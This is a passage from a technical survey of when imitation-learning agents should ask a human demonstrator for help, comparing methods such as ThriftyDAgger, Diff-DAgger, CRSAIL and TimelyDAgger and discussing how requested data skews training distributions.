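An agent can also use its past errors to learn where its policy tends to go wrong. SafeDAgger, an early example of this approach, uses a second network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested it in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the demonstrator. They counted steering as unsafe when the squared error exceeded 0.0025, a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. About a fifth of the initial training examples were unsafe by this measure.

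With this predictor, even a policy trained only by behavioural cloning completed its laps on three new tracks. The demonstrator drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. Over the next three rounds, the learner added 70,000 labels for states that the predictor marked as unsafe, and the policy then drove perfectly without the demonstrator. DAgger improved much more slowly with the same number of labels chosen at random from its own driving.

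Zhang and Cho argue that telling an easy road from a hard one is simpler than driving, so the predictor should generalize better to new states than the policy does. Their sample images suggest that the predictor learned to flag other cars and sharp curves. But it takes its input from the policy's last image-processing layer, so it can't flag a new kind of obstacle if that layer doesn't register it.

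A steering error is also a poor measure of harm. A robot hand can be several centimetres off while it moves through empty air, but not while it brings a fork to someone's mouth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore added an estimate of whether the task will succeed. The agent learns a function Q that predicts the chance of reaching the goal from a state s after an action a, and its risk score is:

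Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The agent asks if either the risk or the ensemble's disagreement is above its threshold, so it can ask at a familiar bottleneck where all its networks agree but past attempts have often failed. In unfamiliar states, it asks regardless of the risk score, because the estimate of Q is only reliable near the states it was trained on.

Q also discounts later success. If each step multiplies the value of success by 0.99, a goal that the robot is certain to reach in 50 steps has a Q of about 0.61 and a risk of 0.39. A high risk score can therefore mean that the robot is likely to fail or just that it is many steps from the goal.

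Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With ThriftyDAgger, the people performed 58% better and the robots 80% better than with the next best method. But the novelty half of ThriftyDAgger's rule still uses ensemble disagreement, so the pillar remains a problem.

### Familiar actions and familiar states

An agent can deal with the pillar by checking whether its chosen action is familiar, regardless of whether other policies would choose it. Diff-DAgger does this with a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the learner adds noise to the demonstrator's actions and trains the network to remove it. The training loss is the size of the remaining error.

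Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, reuse that loss while the robot is working:

1. The policy generates an action for the current observation.
2. The system adds many samples of noise to this action and measures how well the network removes them.
3. It compares the average loss with the losses on the training data.
4. If the loss exceeds a high percentile of those training losses for several steps in a row, the robot asks the demonstrator to take over.

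If an agent has learned to pass a pillar on either side, both actions are familiar, so the diffusion loss should be low for both. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that can go either way round a circle. The diffusion loss stayed low where the routes split, even though the members of an ensemble disagreed there as if the situation were unfamiliar. The loss was high when the agent was off both routes.

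Diff-DAgger was tested on policies for three simulated robot-arm tasks, each trained until it succeeded about half the time. The test ran 100 episodes of each task and checked whether the agent would have asked in the episodes that failed, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Diff-DAgger's F1 score was 42.7% higher than that of ensemble disagreement and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger's. With the same number of demonstrations, it also completed more tasks. However, a low loss only means that the action resembles what the demonstrator did in similar-looking states, so it can't reveal when two such states need different actions.

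An agent can also ignore actions and measure how unfamiliar the state is. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) presents CRSAIL, which measures this as the distance from the current state to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the labelled states. A state near the pillar that the demonstrator has often visited has close neighbours whichever way they went around it, so it doesn't count as unfamiliar. The agent finishes its episode before sending the unfamiliar states for labelling, so nobody has to be ready to take over.

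CRSAIL sets the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past scores to find a limit that a new score will exceed with a known probability. CRSAIL runs the first policy, computes a score for each of the N states it reaches, and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a chosen rate α, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, and a new score from the same source will exceed it at most 5% of the time.

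Firouzkouhi and colleagues compared four methods on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The demonstrators were trained programs. Each method had 25 runs per task, with starting datasets of different sizes. The table gives the ask rate as a share of DAgger's requests and, in brackets, the number of runs in which the policy reached 95% of the demonstrator's average reward:

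| Method | Double pendulum | Pushing | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 100% (25) | 100% (25) | 100% (25) |
| EnsembleDAgger | 10.0% (22) | 54.2% (25) | 86.2% (25) |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.8% (22) | 64.5% (17) | 27.6% (22) |
| CRSAIL | 3.4% (25) | 28.3% (25) | 36.7% (24) |

CRSAIL did best on the first two tasks. On the hopping task, ThriftyDAgger made fewer requests, though it failed to reach the target in three runs. The demonstrator there usually fell after a few hops, so its recordings contained many states from just before a fall. Such a state counts as familiar by CRSAIL's measure, even though the agent is about to fall. The states in these tasks are lists of at most 23 numbers, giving exact positions and speeds. Distance between camera images would be much less reliable, because a change in lighting can alter every pixel without changing the right action.

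### Letting the person decide

The alternative to all these scores is for the demonstrator to watch the agent and take over when it seems to need help. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) proposed this human-gated version of DAgger in *HG-DAgger*. A person may notice dangers that no score measures, such as a child about to run into the road. But someone must watch the agent all the time, including the long stretches when nothing goes wrong, and one person can't watch a whole fleet of robots.

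HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to set a threshold for later use. Each time the person steps in, it records how much the ensemble's networks disagree, and it derives the threshold from those values, relying mostly on takeovers late in training. The threshold reflects when a person became worried, but it also depends on that person's reaction time and habits. It only helps if disagreement was high at those moments. If the person stepped in because all the networks agreed on a wrong action, the recorded disagreement would be low, and a threshold based on it would lead to constant requests.

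### From a budget to a threshold

A designer can also set the threshold from the amount of help available. Suppose a person can answer 20 requests an hour, and the agent makes one decision a second. The agent can then ask at 20 of every 3,600 decisions, or about 0.56%. The designer runs the policy, records its scores and sets the threshold at the 99.44th percentile. With 10,000 recorded scores, that is roughly the 56th highest. For the kart, which makes five decisions a second, 20 requests an hour would cover only 0.11% of steps.

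ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds in this way, but it applies the budget to novelty and risk separately. If each test flags 0.56% of steps and they never flag the same step, the agent asks at 1.11% of steps, or 40 times an hour. In the comparison by Firouzkouhi and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger's actual rates were 9.8% for the double pendulum (target 10%), 64.5% for pushing (target 40%) and 27.6% for hopping (target 25%). The use of two tests and the length of the takeovers may each explain part of the excess on the pushing task, since every step the demonstrator controls during a takeover produces another label.

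The share of steps is also a rough guide to how often a person has to stop what they are doing. A robot that is stuck for six seconds may exceed the threshold six times in a row, but if the demonstrator takes over at the first of these, it is one interruption. Hoque and colleagues express the total burden as:

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost switching to the person and back, and I is the length of a takeover. Twenty takeovers of 15 seconds, with 10 seconds lost to switching each time, take up 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes of the hour.

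A budget limits the person's effort but not the danger of the agent acting without help it needs. If the agent needs help at 2% of its steps and may ask at 0.56%, it will act alone at most of those steps, even if its score identifies them perfectly. If it has become fully competent, the same percentile threshold will still produce 20 requests an hour. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or stop it from finishing the task.

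### What distribution shift does to a threshold

A threshold set at a percentile of the scores from one set of data can produce a very different rate of requests on another. Suppose the designers set the kart's threshold on a dry track, and half the images from a wet track score above it. With one decision a second, the agent would then ask 1,800 times an hour instead of 20. But if all the networks respond to reflections on the wet track in the same wrong way, their disagreement scores may fall, and the agent may stop asking just when it most needs help.

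Conformal prediction doesn't remove this problem, because its guarantee requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Firouzkouhi and colleagues point out that an agent's scores break this condition because each state depends on the one before it and the policy changes after every round of training. They treat the guarantee as an idealised reference and α as a practical control.

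In the experiments, α was 0.93 or 0.95, so more than nine in ten of the first policy's states counted as unfamiliar. Over all of training, the ask rate was 3.4% on the double pendulum and 28.3% on the pushing task. The threshold stayed fixed while the set of labelled states grew, so the agent spent more and more of its time near states that already had labels.

The designers could recalibrate the threshold after each round, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of the current policy's scores always marks about 5% of its states as unfamiliar, however good the policy has become. Firouzkouhi and colleagues considered periodic recalibration and found that it largely stopped the ask rate from falling as the agent learned. With a fixed threshold, the distance that counts as unfamiliar stays the same, but the ask rate can end up far from its target. Recalibration keeps the rate near the target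 by changing that distance.

Distribution shift can also occur when no one is available to ask. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) consider a robot whose sensor fails while working unattended. They trained each network in an ensemble on a different random subset of the sensors, so a single failure disrupts only some of the networks. Those networks then retrain towards the ensemble's combined action, which gives more weight to the more confident networks. In simulation, the robot recovered most of its performance, while ensembles whose networks all received every sensor reading could not. The same design might improve a rule for when to ask, since a broken sensor would be more likely to make the networks disagree.

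### Handing control back

Once the demonstrator has taken over, the agent needs a rule for when to resume. If a single threshold decides both when to hand over and when to resume, control can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose the demonstrator has control whenever the score is above 0.50, and the score goes 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.47. Control changes hands four times in four steps.

LazyDAgger prevents this with two thresholds, a higher one for starting a takeover and a lower one for ending it. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30, the same five scores lead to one takeover, which lasts until the score drops below 0.30. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger across three simulated tasks. It reports the same reduction on a physical robot handling fabric, along with a 60% higher success rate.

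In ThriftyDAgger, the agent compares the person's actions during a takeover with what it would have done. It resumes control only when the two are close and its estimated risk is below the median of past states. Diff-DAgger starts a takeover only after several high scores in a row, so that brief fluctuations don't trigger one, and then lets the demonstrator finish the task.

A designer who uses two thresholds has to set both well. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) tested LazyDAgger with different pairs of thresholds on a simulated pendulum with a maximum reward of 1,000. The trained policy got 1,000 with thresholds of 0.5 and 1, about 710 with 1 and 3, and only 24 with 2 and 5, presumably because the agent hardly ever asked.

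Lemmel and colleagues' method computes a tube around the states that the demonstrator is likely to pass through at each moment, and the agent asks when it gets too close to the tube's wall. The method needed fewer switches than LazyDAgger on the four tasks they compared. Their results only partly support their claim that it needs no tuning for each task. When the agent asked only at the wall and resumed control 90% of the way from the tube's center to the wall, its reward on the pendulum fell to about 510. The method also requires tracking how far into the episode the agent is, which is hard if the task can pause or vary in speed.

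### Confidence in language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so it has a built-in confidence score. A calibrated model would be right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut and colleagues (2025) tested 15 chat models on five datasets. The models were miscalibrated, but their probabilities still helped to predict which answers were correct.

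An asking rule can work with overconfident scores, because it only needs to separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to one group of answers, which are right 85% of the time, and 0.90 to another, which are right half the time. Both figures are too high, but a threshold of 0.95 would still send the weaker group to a person. The designers would have to find that threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers, since a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model is right 95% of the time.

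A task with many steps is much more complex than a multiple-choice question, because each action changes what the agent faces next. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 98% of the time at each of 20 steps completes all of them without an error only about 67% of the time, so the whole task can be risky even when each step looks safe. The probability a model assigns to text also depends on wording, so an agent may be unsure how to phrase a command but quite sure what it should do, or the reverse.

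Robots controlled by vision-language-action models offer some recent evidence on longer tasks. These systems extend a language model to take in camera images and output movements. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, compared several scores on simulated tasks such as stacking cubes and opening a drawer. They recorded episodes without help and measured how well each score picked out the failures, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The averages below cover eleven tasks with one model, π0.5:

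| Score | Average |
|---|---|
| Unusual patterns in the features passed from the language model to the part that generates movements | 96.9 |
| CRSAIL's distance to known states | 93.8 |
| Diffusion loss, as in Diff-DAgger | 85.3 |
| Consistency among repeated samples of the action | 65.7 |

The scores based on unfamiliar input did better than those based on the agent's actions, probably partly because of how the test was designed. Zhao and colleagues made the tasks harder by moving, turning or replacing objects, so most failures would have involved something visibly new. An unfamiliarity score would be less useful if the agent failed in an ordinary scene.

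### When a takeover should begin

Detecting a coming failure doesn't determine how early the demonstrator should step in. If the robot can reach for a drawer but can't grasp an object inside it, a demonstrator who takes over at the start will fill the recording with reaching, which the robot can already do. If the demonstrator waits until a grasp has failed, the recording may show how to recover from the mistake but miss part of the grasp itself.

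Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of timing by starting takeovers at six fixed points in the drawer task. Each version of the policy trained on the same number of demonstrator actions. The success rate was 42% when the demonstrator took over immediately and 78% when they took over at step 80.

TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold after each takeover, using the demonstrator's first few actions:

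- If the demonstrator begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the system lowers the threshold.
- If there was nothing to undo and the policy would have done much the same as the demonstrator, the request probably came too early, and the system raises the threshold.
- In any other case, the threshold stays where it is.

The starting threshold is based on the highest score in each of a set of successful episodes, not on the scores of individual steps. This suits takeovers that last until the end of the task, because a single step above the threshold is enough to end the robot's attempt. If 0.56% of steps were above the threshold, an episode of 1,000 steps would have five or six of them.

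Zhao and colleagues tested the whole method, TimelyDAgger, in 15 combinations of task and model, again with equal numbers of demonstrator actions. It led to the highest success rate in 13. In one cube-stacking task, the policy trained with TimelyDAgger succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 49% for a policy trained on complete demonstrations, 34% for Diff-DAgger and 29% for human-gated takeover.

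The results for the other methods suggest that badly timed requests can be worse than none. Complete demonstrations, which involve no asking rule, led to better policies than human-gated takeover in 12 of the 15 combinations, and better than Diff-DAgger in eight. But these simulations involved no people. A program with full knowledge of the task gave the demonstrations, and "human-gated" takeover began when a fixed rule detected a failure. An attentive person might well have stepped in sooner. In a test with a physical robot that plugged in a cable, human-gated takeover beat complete demonstrations, and TimelyDAgger did better than both.

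## How requested data changes the training distribution

An asking rule also determines which states end up in the training data. With DAgger, states appear in the new data in proportion to how often the agent visits them, but an agent that asks only when it is uncertain collects mostly unusual states. Unless the designers correct for this, the next policy trains on those states as if they were typical.

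### The states an agent asks about

Let d_D(s) be how often the demonstrator reaches a state s, and d_L(s) how often the learner reaches it with its current policy. If the agent asks in state s with probability g(s), the states in the requested data have a distribution of their own:

d_R(s) = d_L(s) g(s) / G

Here G is the ask rate, the sum of d_L(s) g(s) over all states. If requested data makes up a share λ of the training set, the policy trains on the mixture

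(1 − λ) d_D(s) + λ d_R(s)

but then acts in states that follow d_L(s). In DAgger, g(s) is 1 everywhere, so d_R and d_L are the same.

Suppose the kart visits 1,000 states, 100 of them unfamiliar, and the agent asks in 2% of the familiar states and 80% of the unfamiliar ones:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Share unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| States visited | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Chance of asking | 2% | 80% | |
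| Answers | 18 | 80 | 82% |
| Weight per answer | 50 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted total | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The more original demonstrations there are, the more they dilute this skew. With 1,000 recorded states, all familiar, the combined training set is 7% unfamiliar, which happens to be close to the 10% in use. With 100 recorded states, it is 40% unfamiliar. Even in the larger set, most of the familiar states come from the demonstrator's driving, so they show bends taken well centred, not slightly wide as the learner takes them.

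### Undoing the skew with weights

A learner can restore the proportions by giving each answer a weight of 1/g(s), as the last two rows of the table show. An answer then counts for more if the agent was unlikely to ask for it. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) analyses this method for a learner that receives unlabelled examples one at a time and must decide immediately whether to request each label. The learner requests each label with a probability p that it computes for that example, and gives any label it receives the weight 1/p.

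If the learner requests an example's label with probability p and weights its loss ℓ by 1/p, the example contributes ℓ/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, the same as if the learner had requested every label. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction can be exact because the learner set the probabilities itself, so the skew in its sample is known.

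Suppose the kart's policy is wrong in 3% of the familiar states and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 67 of the 1,000 states, or 6.7%. On average, it would be wrong in about 33% of the 98 states with answers, so an unweighted estimate would make it look far worse than it is. With the weights, the expected estimate is 6.7%.

The weights make any single estimate less reliable, though. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

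(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (18 × 50² + 80 × 1.25²) ≈ 22

The 98 weighted answers are only about as informative as 22 answers from randomly chosen states, because the 18 from familiar states carry 90% of the weight. If the policy is right in all 18, its estimated error rate is about 4%. One mistake among them raises the estimate to 9%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the learner will eventually find the best policy it can represent if p never falls below some minimum, m. In the worst case, it needs 2/m² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 5,000 times as many when m is 2%.

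Weighting can't correct for states where the agent has no chance of asking, because there are no answers there to weight. Most asking rules have this problem, because the agent always asks above the threshold and never below it. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the weighted estimate then leaves out the loss in those states. If the kart never asked in familiar states, its estimated error rate would be 4.0%, and the data would not reveal the missing 2.7 percentage points.

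Farquhar and colleagues suggest sometimes choosing at random, so that every state could be selected. For an agent, this means requesting some demonstrations in states where it is already confident. At one decision a second, asking in 2% of the familiar states would take about 65 requests an hour, more than three times the budget of 20 in the earlier example.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a version that needs no minimum p. The learner keeps every candidate policy that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one, and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of them. Where all the candidates agree, p is zero, because an answer would change all their losses equally and couldn't help the learner choose between them. This argument requires every good candidate in the class to agree, so agreement among the five networks of an ensemble doesn't show that asking would be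 pointless.

An agent that finishes an episode and then picks M of its N states for labelling needs different weights, because each pick changes which states are left. Farquhar and colleagues derive the weight for the m-th pick:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here q is the probability that this pick would select the chosen state. If the agent picks uniformly at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1, as it should be.

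### When the skew does harm

Under covariate shift, a policy that can match the demonstrator in every state could learn from almost any mixture of states, given enough examples of each. The proportions matter more when the policy can't match the demonstrator everywhere, because reducing its errors in some states can increase them in others.

In an extreme case, the kart's policy can't tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones and must give the same steering value in both. The player steers 0 in the familiar states and 0.8 in the unfamiliar ones. A value of 0.08 minimises the squared error over the 1,000 visited states, but the best value over the 98 unweighted answers is 0.65, which would make the kart swerve hard on every straight. Applying the weights to the answers brings the best value back to 0.08.

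Farquhar and colleagues found a milder form of this when they fitted a straight line to curved data. The learner had selected mostly unusual points, which pulled the line away from the rest of the data. With the weights, the line came close to the one they would have got by labelling all the data.

When Farquhar and colleagues trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, however, the weights removed the bias from estimates of its error but made the trained network slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that had been cancelling out. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while a training set full of difficult examples pushes the loss up. The weights remove only the second bias. In further tests with other images and another kind of network, the weights again made little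 difference or did slight harm.

Most of the agents described so far use neural networks, so training on unweighted answers may well be better for them. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the weights to matter less when the training data differs from the test data for other reasons, as it usually does for an agent whose policy keeps changing. They do recommend using weights to measure a finished model's performance.

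A designer may want to keep some of the skew. Restoring the proportions minimises the average loss, which gives a steering error on a straight the same weight as one at the edge, though only the error at the edge is likely to cause a fall.

The demonstrator's answers can also be wrong. Suppose the demonstrator gives the wrong action in 1% of familiar states and in 10% of unfamiliar ones, which are harder to judge. If all 1,000 states were labelled, 1.9% of the labels would be wrong, compared with about 8% of the 98 answers the agent requests. Weighting could make this worse, because one wrong label in a familiar state would count 50 times.

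Noise also causes the agent to keep requesting demonstrations. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis, the number of requests over T examples includes a term proportional to ηT, where η is the lowest loss that any candidate can achieve. They prove that no active learner can avoid such a term. If the answers are noisy, or no candidate matches the demonstrator, η stays above zero, so the agent continues to make requests however many examples it sees.

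### Asking about what the agent cannot learn

An agent can waste many of its requests on states where the answer is consistent but beyond its ability to learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found this problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They tested eight methods for choosing which questions to label, with five models and four datasets. Like many asking rules, the methods used low confidence, disagreement or distance from the labelled data. Overall, these methods did no better than choosing questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

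To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the answers and recorded its confidence in the correct one as training went on. For 25–30% of the questions in the datasets, that confidence stayed low throughout. They looked at 100 of these questions from two datasets, and all fell into a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol meant. Others were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when it held several things.

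Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. The selection methods chose them early and moved on to easier questions only when the outliers began to run out. Methods based on uncertainty kept selecting them because the models had low confidence in their answers to these questions. Methods based on distance chose them because they looked unlike the labelled data. They still looked different after the model had labels for similar questions, because it never learned to represent them well.

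When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, the selection methods became up to two or three times as efficient as random choice. Smaller cuts helped less. This confirms that outliers were the problem, but it isn't a practical fix, because finding them required the answers to every question. A new test would also turn up different outliers, because today's models can read text in images.

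For an agent, the equivalent is a state in which the demonstrator relies on something the agent can't observe. A delivery robot's supervisor might choose the left or right corridor based on a radio message that the robot doesn't receive. The supervisor has a clear reason for each choice, but no number of demonstrations will let the robot predict the choice.

Suppose 30 of the kart's 100 unfamiliar states are like this. In the first round, they account for 24 of the 98 answers. If retraining makes the other 70 familiar, the agent will make about 43 requests over the next 1,000 states, and 24 of them will still concern the 30 states it can't learn. The ask rate more than halves, but the share of wasted requests rises from about a quarter to over half.

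An agent that requests demonstrations based on diversity alone won't necessarily keep asking forever. When CRSAIL measures distance between lists of positions and speeds, it stops asking about a state once enough labelled states are nearby, whether or not the policy has learned from them. This saves the demonstrator's time, but the agent must then act alone even in states it still can't handle.

### Each retraining puts the old data out of date

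The learners in these studies choose from a fixed collection or stream of examples, whereas an agent's mistakes affect what it meets next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a yellow light. A driver who is braking is almost always still braking a moment later, so a policy that receives its own last action as an input can match the recordings well by repeating that action. If it then brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, and it keeps braking.

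Other researchers have called this causal confusion, the same mistake as the coffee robot's reliance on the lamp. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is covariate shift made worse by feedback. In the experiments they discuss, the policy can observe everything that affects the demonstrator's choice, so behavioural cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation. It fails because the data is limited or the policy can't represent the rule.

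Asking for help can break this cycle within an episode, but it starts a slower one between rounds of training. Each new policy reaches different states, and the agent asks about those instead. Suppose all 100 unfamiliar states were at the edge before a sharp bend, where the kart used to fall off. After retraining, the kart gets round the bend and reaches 90 unfamiliar states on a bridge beyond it, and only 10 at the edge. The 80 answers about the edge now describe 1% of the states the kart visits, and the agent has no answers about the bridge.

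The weights go out of date too. A weight of 1/g(s) restores the proportions of the policy that made the request. To match the new policy, each old answer needs the weight

d_new(s) / (d_old(s) g_old(s))

For the edge states, this is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.13, down from 1.25. For the bridge, d_old(s) is zero, so again there is no data to weight and the agent has to ask for demonstrations there.

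If the designers discarded the old answers, the kart might start falling off at the edge again. DAgger also keeps its old data, but its guarantee assumes labels for every state the learner visits. An agent that asks only when uncertain has no labels for the states where it was wrongly confident.

### How long takeovers move the data away from the learner

The learner reaches only the first state of a takeover by itself, and the demonstrator's actions determine the rest. Suppose the player takes over at the edge for 100 steps and needs 10 of them to bring the kart back to the middle. The other 90 steps show ordinary driving, which the original demonstrations already cover. The 10 recovery steps come from a skilled driver, so they don't show what to do if the learner turns back too sharply.

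Short takeovers would keep the data closer to the learner's own states. But Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, point out that frequent switching makes a robot hard for a person to control. Their method lets the demonstrator keep control for longer and then adds artificial recoveries to the recording:

1. The system compares the demonstrator's actions along the recorded path with the actions the policy would have taken. This shows in which directions the policy tends to err.
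2. In a simulator, the policy follows the path while the system pulls it towards the demonstrator's actions with varying strength. From these runs, the system estimates how far the policy would stray without the pull.
3. The system scatters artificial states around the path, as far out as the policy is likely to stray, and labels each with a short movement back to the path.

Wang and Kantor first tested this on a simulated flat, three-jointed arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. Behavioural cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time, and five rounds of takeovers raised this to 87.3% without artificial recoveries. Adding them improved success by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the rounds. Wang and Kantor believe the recoveries helped by covering states that the takeovers had missed. If so, missing those states did only modest harm in this task.

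On a more realistic simulation of a robot arm reaching for an engine lever, takeovers alone left the success rate almost unchanged, at 58.1% after two rounds compared with 58.0% for behavioural cloning. The rate was 63.4% when the training data included artificial recoveries. Most failures were collisions in the first second, so the takeovers covered few of the states that mattered. These results come from only three repeats, which varied a good deal. The demonstrator in both tasks was a path-planning program, so the experiments don't show how far people's takeovers would drift.

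The flat-arm experiment also provides evidence that requested data goes out of date. Wang and Kantor scattered the artificial states over several fixed distances, measured in multiples of a joint's typical movement per step. In all five repeats, the best distance was 8 to 16 in the first round and only 2 to 4 by the fourth. In the fifth round, the success rate was 84.8% with a distance of 16, lower than the 87.3% with no artificial states. Recoveries from far away helped an early policy that strayed a long way, but they seem to have hindered a later one that stayed closer to the path.

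### Could recorded data be enough?

Designers could avoid these complications if recorded demonstrations were enough by themselves. Foster and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, they can be. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses among a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. The learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which is large when a policy gives the demonstrator's action a low probability. With n recorded episodes and a total reward between 0 and R per episode, its regret is at most

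8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 episodes are enough to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of R. The number is the same whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof uses ρ, the chance that the learner and the demonstrator would choose different actions at least once in an episode. This chance is the same on the learner's episodes as on the demonstrator's, because both reach the same states until they first disagree. The learner can therefore lose at most R × ρ.

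This is compatible with the older bound of T²ε, since R can be as large as T with rewards of up to 1 per step, and ρ can be as large as Tε. Foster and colleagues add that, for a given number of episodes, ε can shrink as the episodes get longer, because a wrong candidate policy has more chances to disagree with the demonstrator. A policy that errs independently in 0.1% of steps would disagree at least once in about 63% of 1,000-step episodes, and five such episodes would rule it out more than 99% of the time.

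The result also depends on using the same policy parameters at every step, as almost all practical systems do. If each step has a separate policy, the number of candidates grows so quickly with T that the quadratic scaling returns, and DAgger can regain its advantage. With a demonstrator who varies, the number of episodes needed can grow with T² even when the parameters are shared. Foster and colleagues prove that asking can't avoid this in general, and that no interactive method improves on their bounds for every set of candidate policies.

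In their experiments, longer episodes did not significantly increase regret on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. Regret did grow with length when a model had to close sequences of brackets, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex policy. But the learner had the same neural network architecture as each demonstrator, so it was able to represent the demonstrator's policy, which nobody can ensure when the demonstrator is a person.

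Three years earlier, Spencer and colleagues had considered what happens without that assumption. They assume unlimited data and describe three levels of difficulty. In the "easy" regime, the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, so recordings are enough. In the "Goldilocks" regime, it can't, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. In the "hard" regime, the learner reaches some states the demonstrator never visits, and errors can grow quadratically unless the learner can ask.

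The last two differ in the ratio of how often the learner visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. If C is the highest such ratio, the extra cost of behavioural cloning is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator then takes over. Suppose the learner spends 10% of its time near the edge and the demonstrator 1%, so C is 10. With T = 100, u = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1 mistake, compared with 10 in the worst case and 0.1 for DAgger. If the demonstrator spends only 0.01% of its time there, C is 1,000 and the bound is 10 again.

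For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to find out which states it reaches, then adjusting the training on the recorded demonstrations to match. One way is to give more weight to states that the learner visits more often than the demonstrator did. This can reduce the performance gap between the learner and the demonstrator to the order of Tε without new requests, but it requires an accurate simulator.

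They also found that behavioural cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks for imitation learning, all of which were in the easy regime. Success on these benchmarks, which include simulated walking, is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on tasks where the learner can't fully match the demonstrator. The kart's failure to improve with more recordings doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, because the kart used a simple linear policy and squared error to imitate a human player, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

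In the scheduling study by Gawas and colleagues, DAgger helped mainly when the demonstrating program knew about future arrivals. The best policies, however, came from a different demonstrator that planned for a range of possible arrivals without knowing which would occur. This suggests that when the demonstrator's extra information is the problem, choosing a demonstrator with the same information as the agent can help more than asking further questions.

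Asking can make a large difference in particular tasks, even when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second corrects for whatever happened. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while one that can ask may take any first action and learn only the much simpler correction.

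In another of their examples, two possible demonstrators are hard to tell apart from recordings, but a single answer at a state neither ever visits would show which one the learner has. An agent that deliberately goes to that state and asks can identify its demonstrator almost at once. DAgger doesn't benefit in this example because it asks only about states its policy happens to reach, and an agent that only adds an uncertainty threshold to DAgger would miss that state too. Foster and colleagues admit that both examples are somewhat contrived.

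## Whether agents learn from the answers

An answer can get an agent through a difficult moment without teaching it anything. Gao and colleagues point out that new information can change a robot's next action without changing its model's parameters. If the player takes over every time the kart nears the edge, the kart will finish its laps, but it may drift just as often on the next lap. To find out whether asking stops the drift, researchers have to train the agent on the answers and compare it with an agent that got the same amount of help in some other way.

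An imitation learner can only copy the demonstrator's answers, while a reinforcement learner also collects rewards from its own practice and so can outperform the demonstrator. But it has to combine the answers with data from its own practice, and this can go wrong in several ways.

### How a reinforcement learner absorbs a demonstration

Many reinforcement learners keep a replay buffer, a large store of past steps from which they draw random batches for training. Each entry records a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. In deep Q-learning, a network Q predicts the total reward that will follow each action, and training moves Q(s, a) towards

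r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

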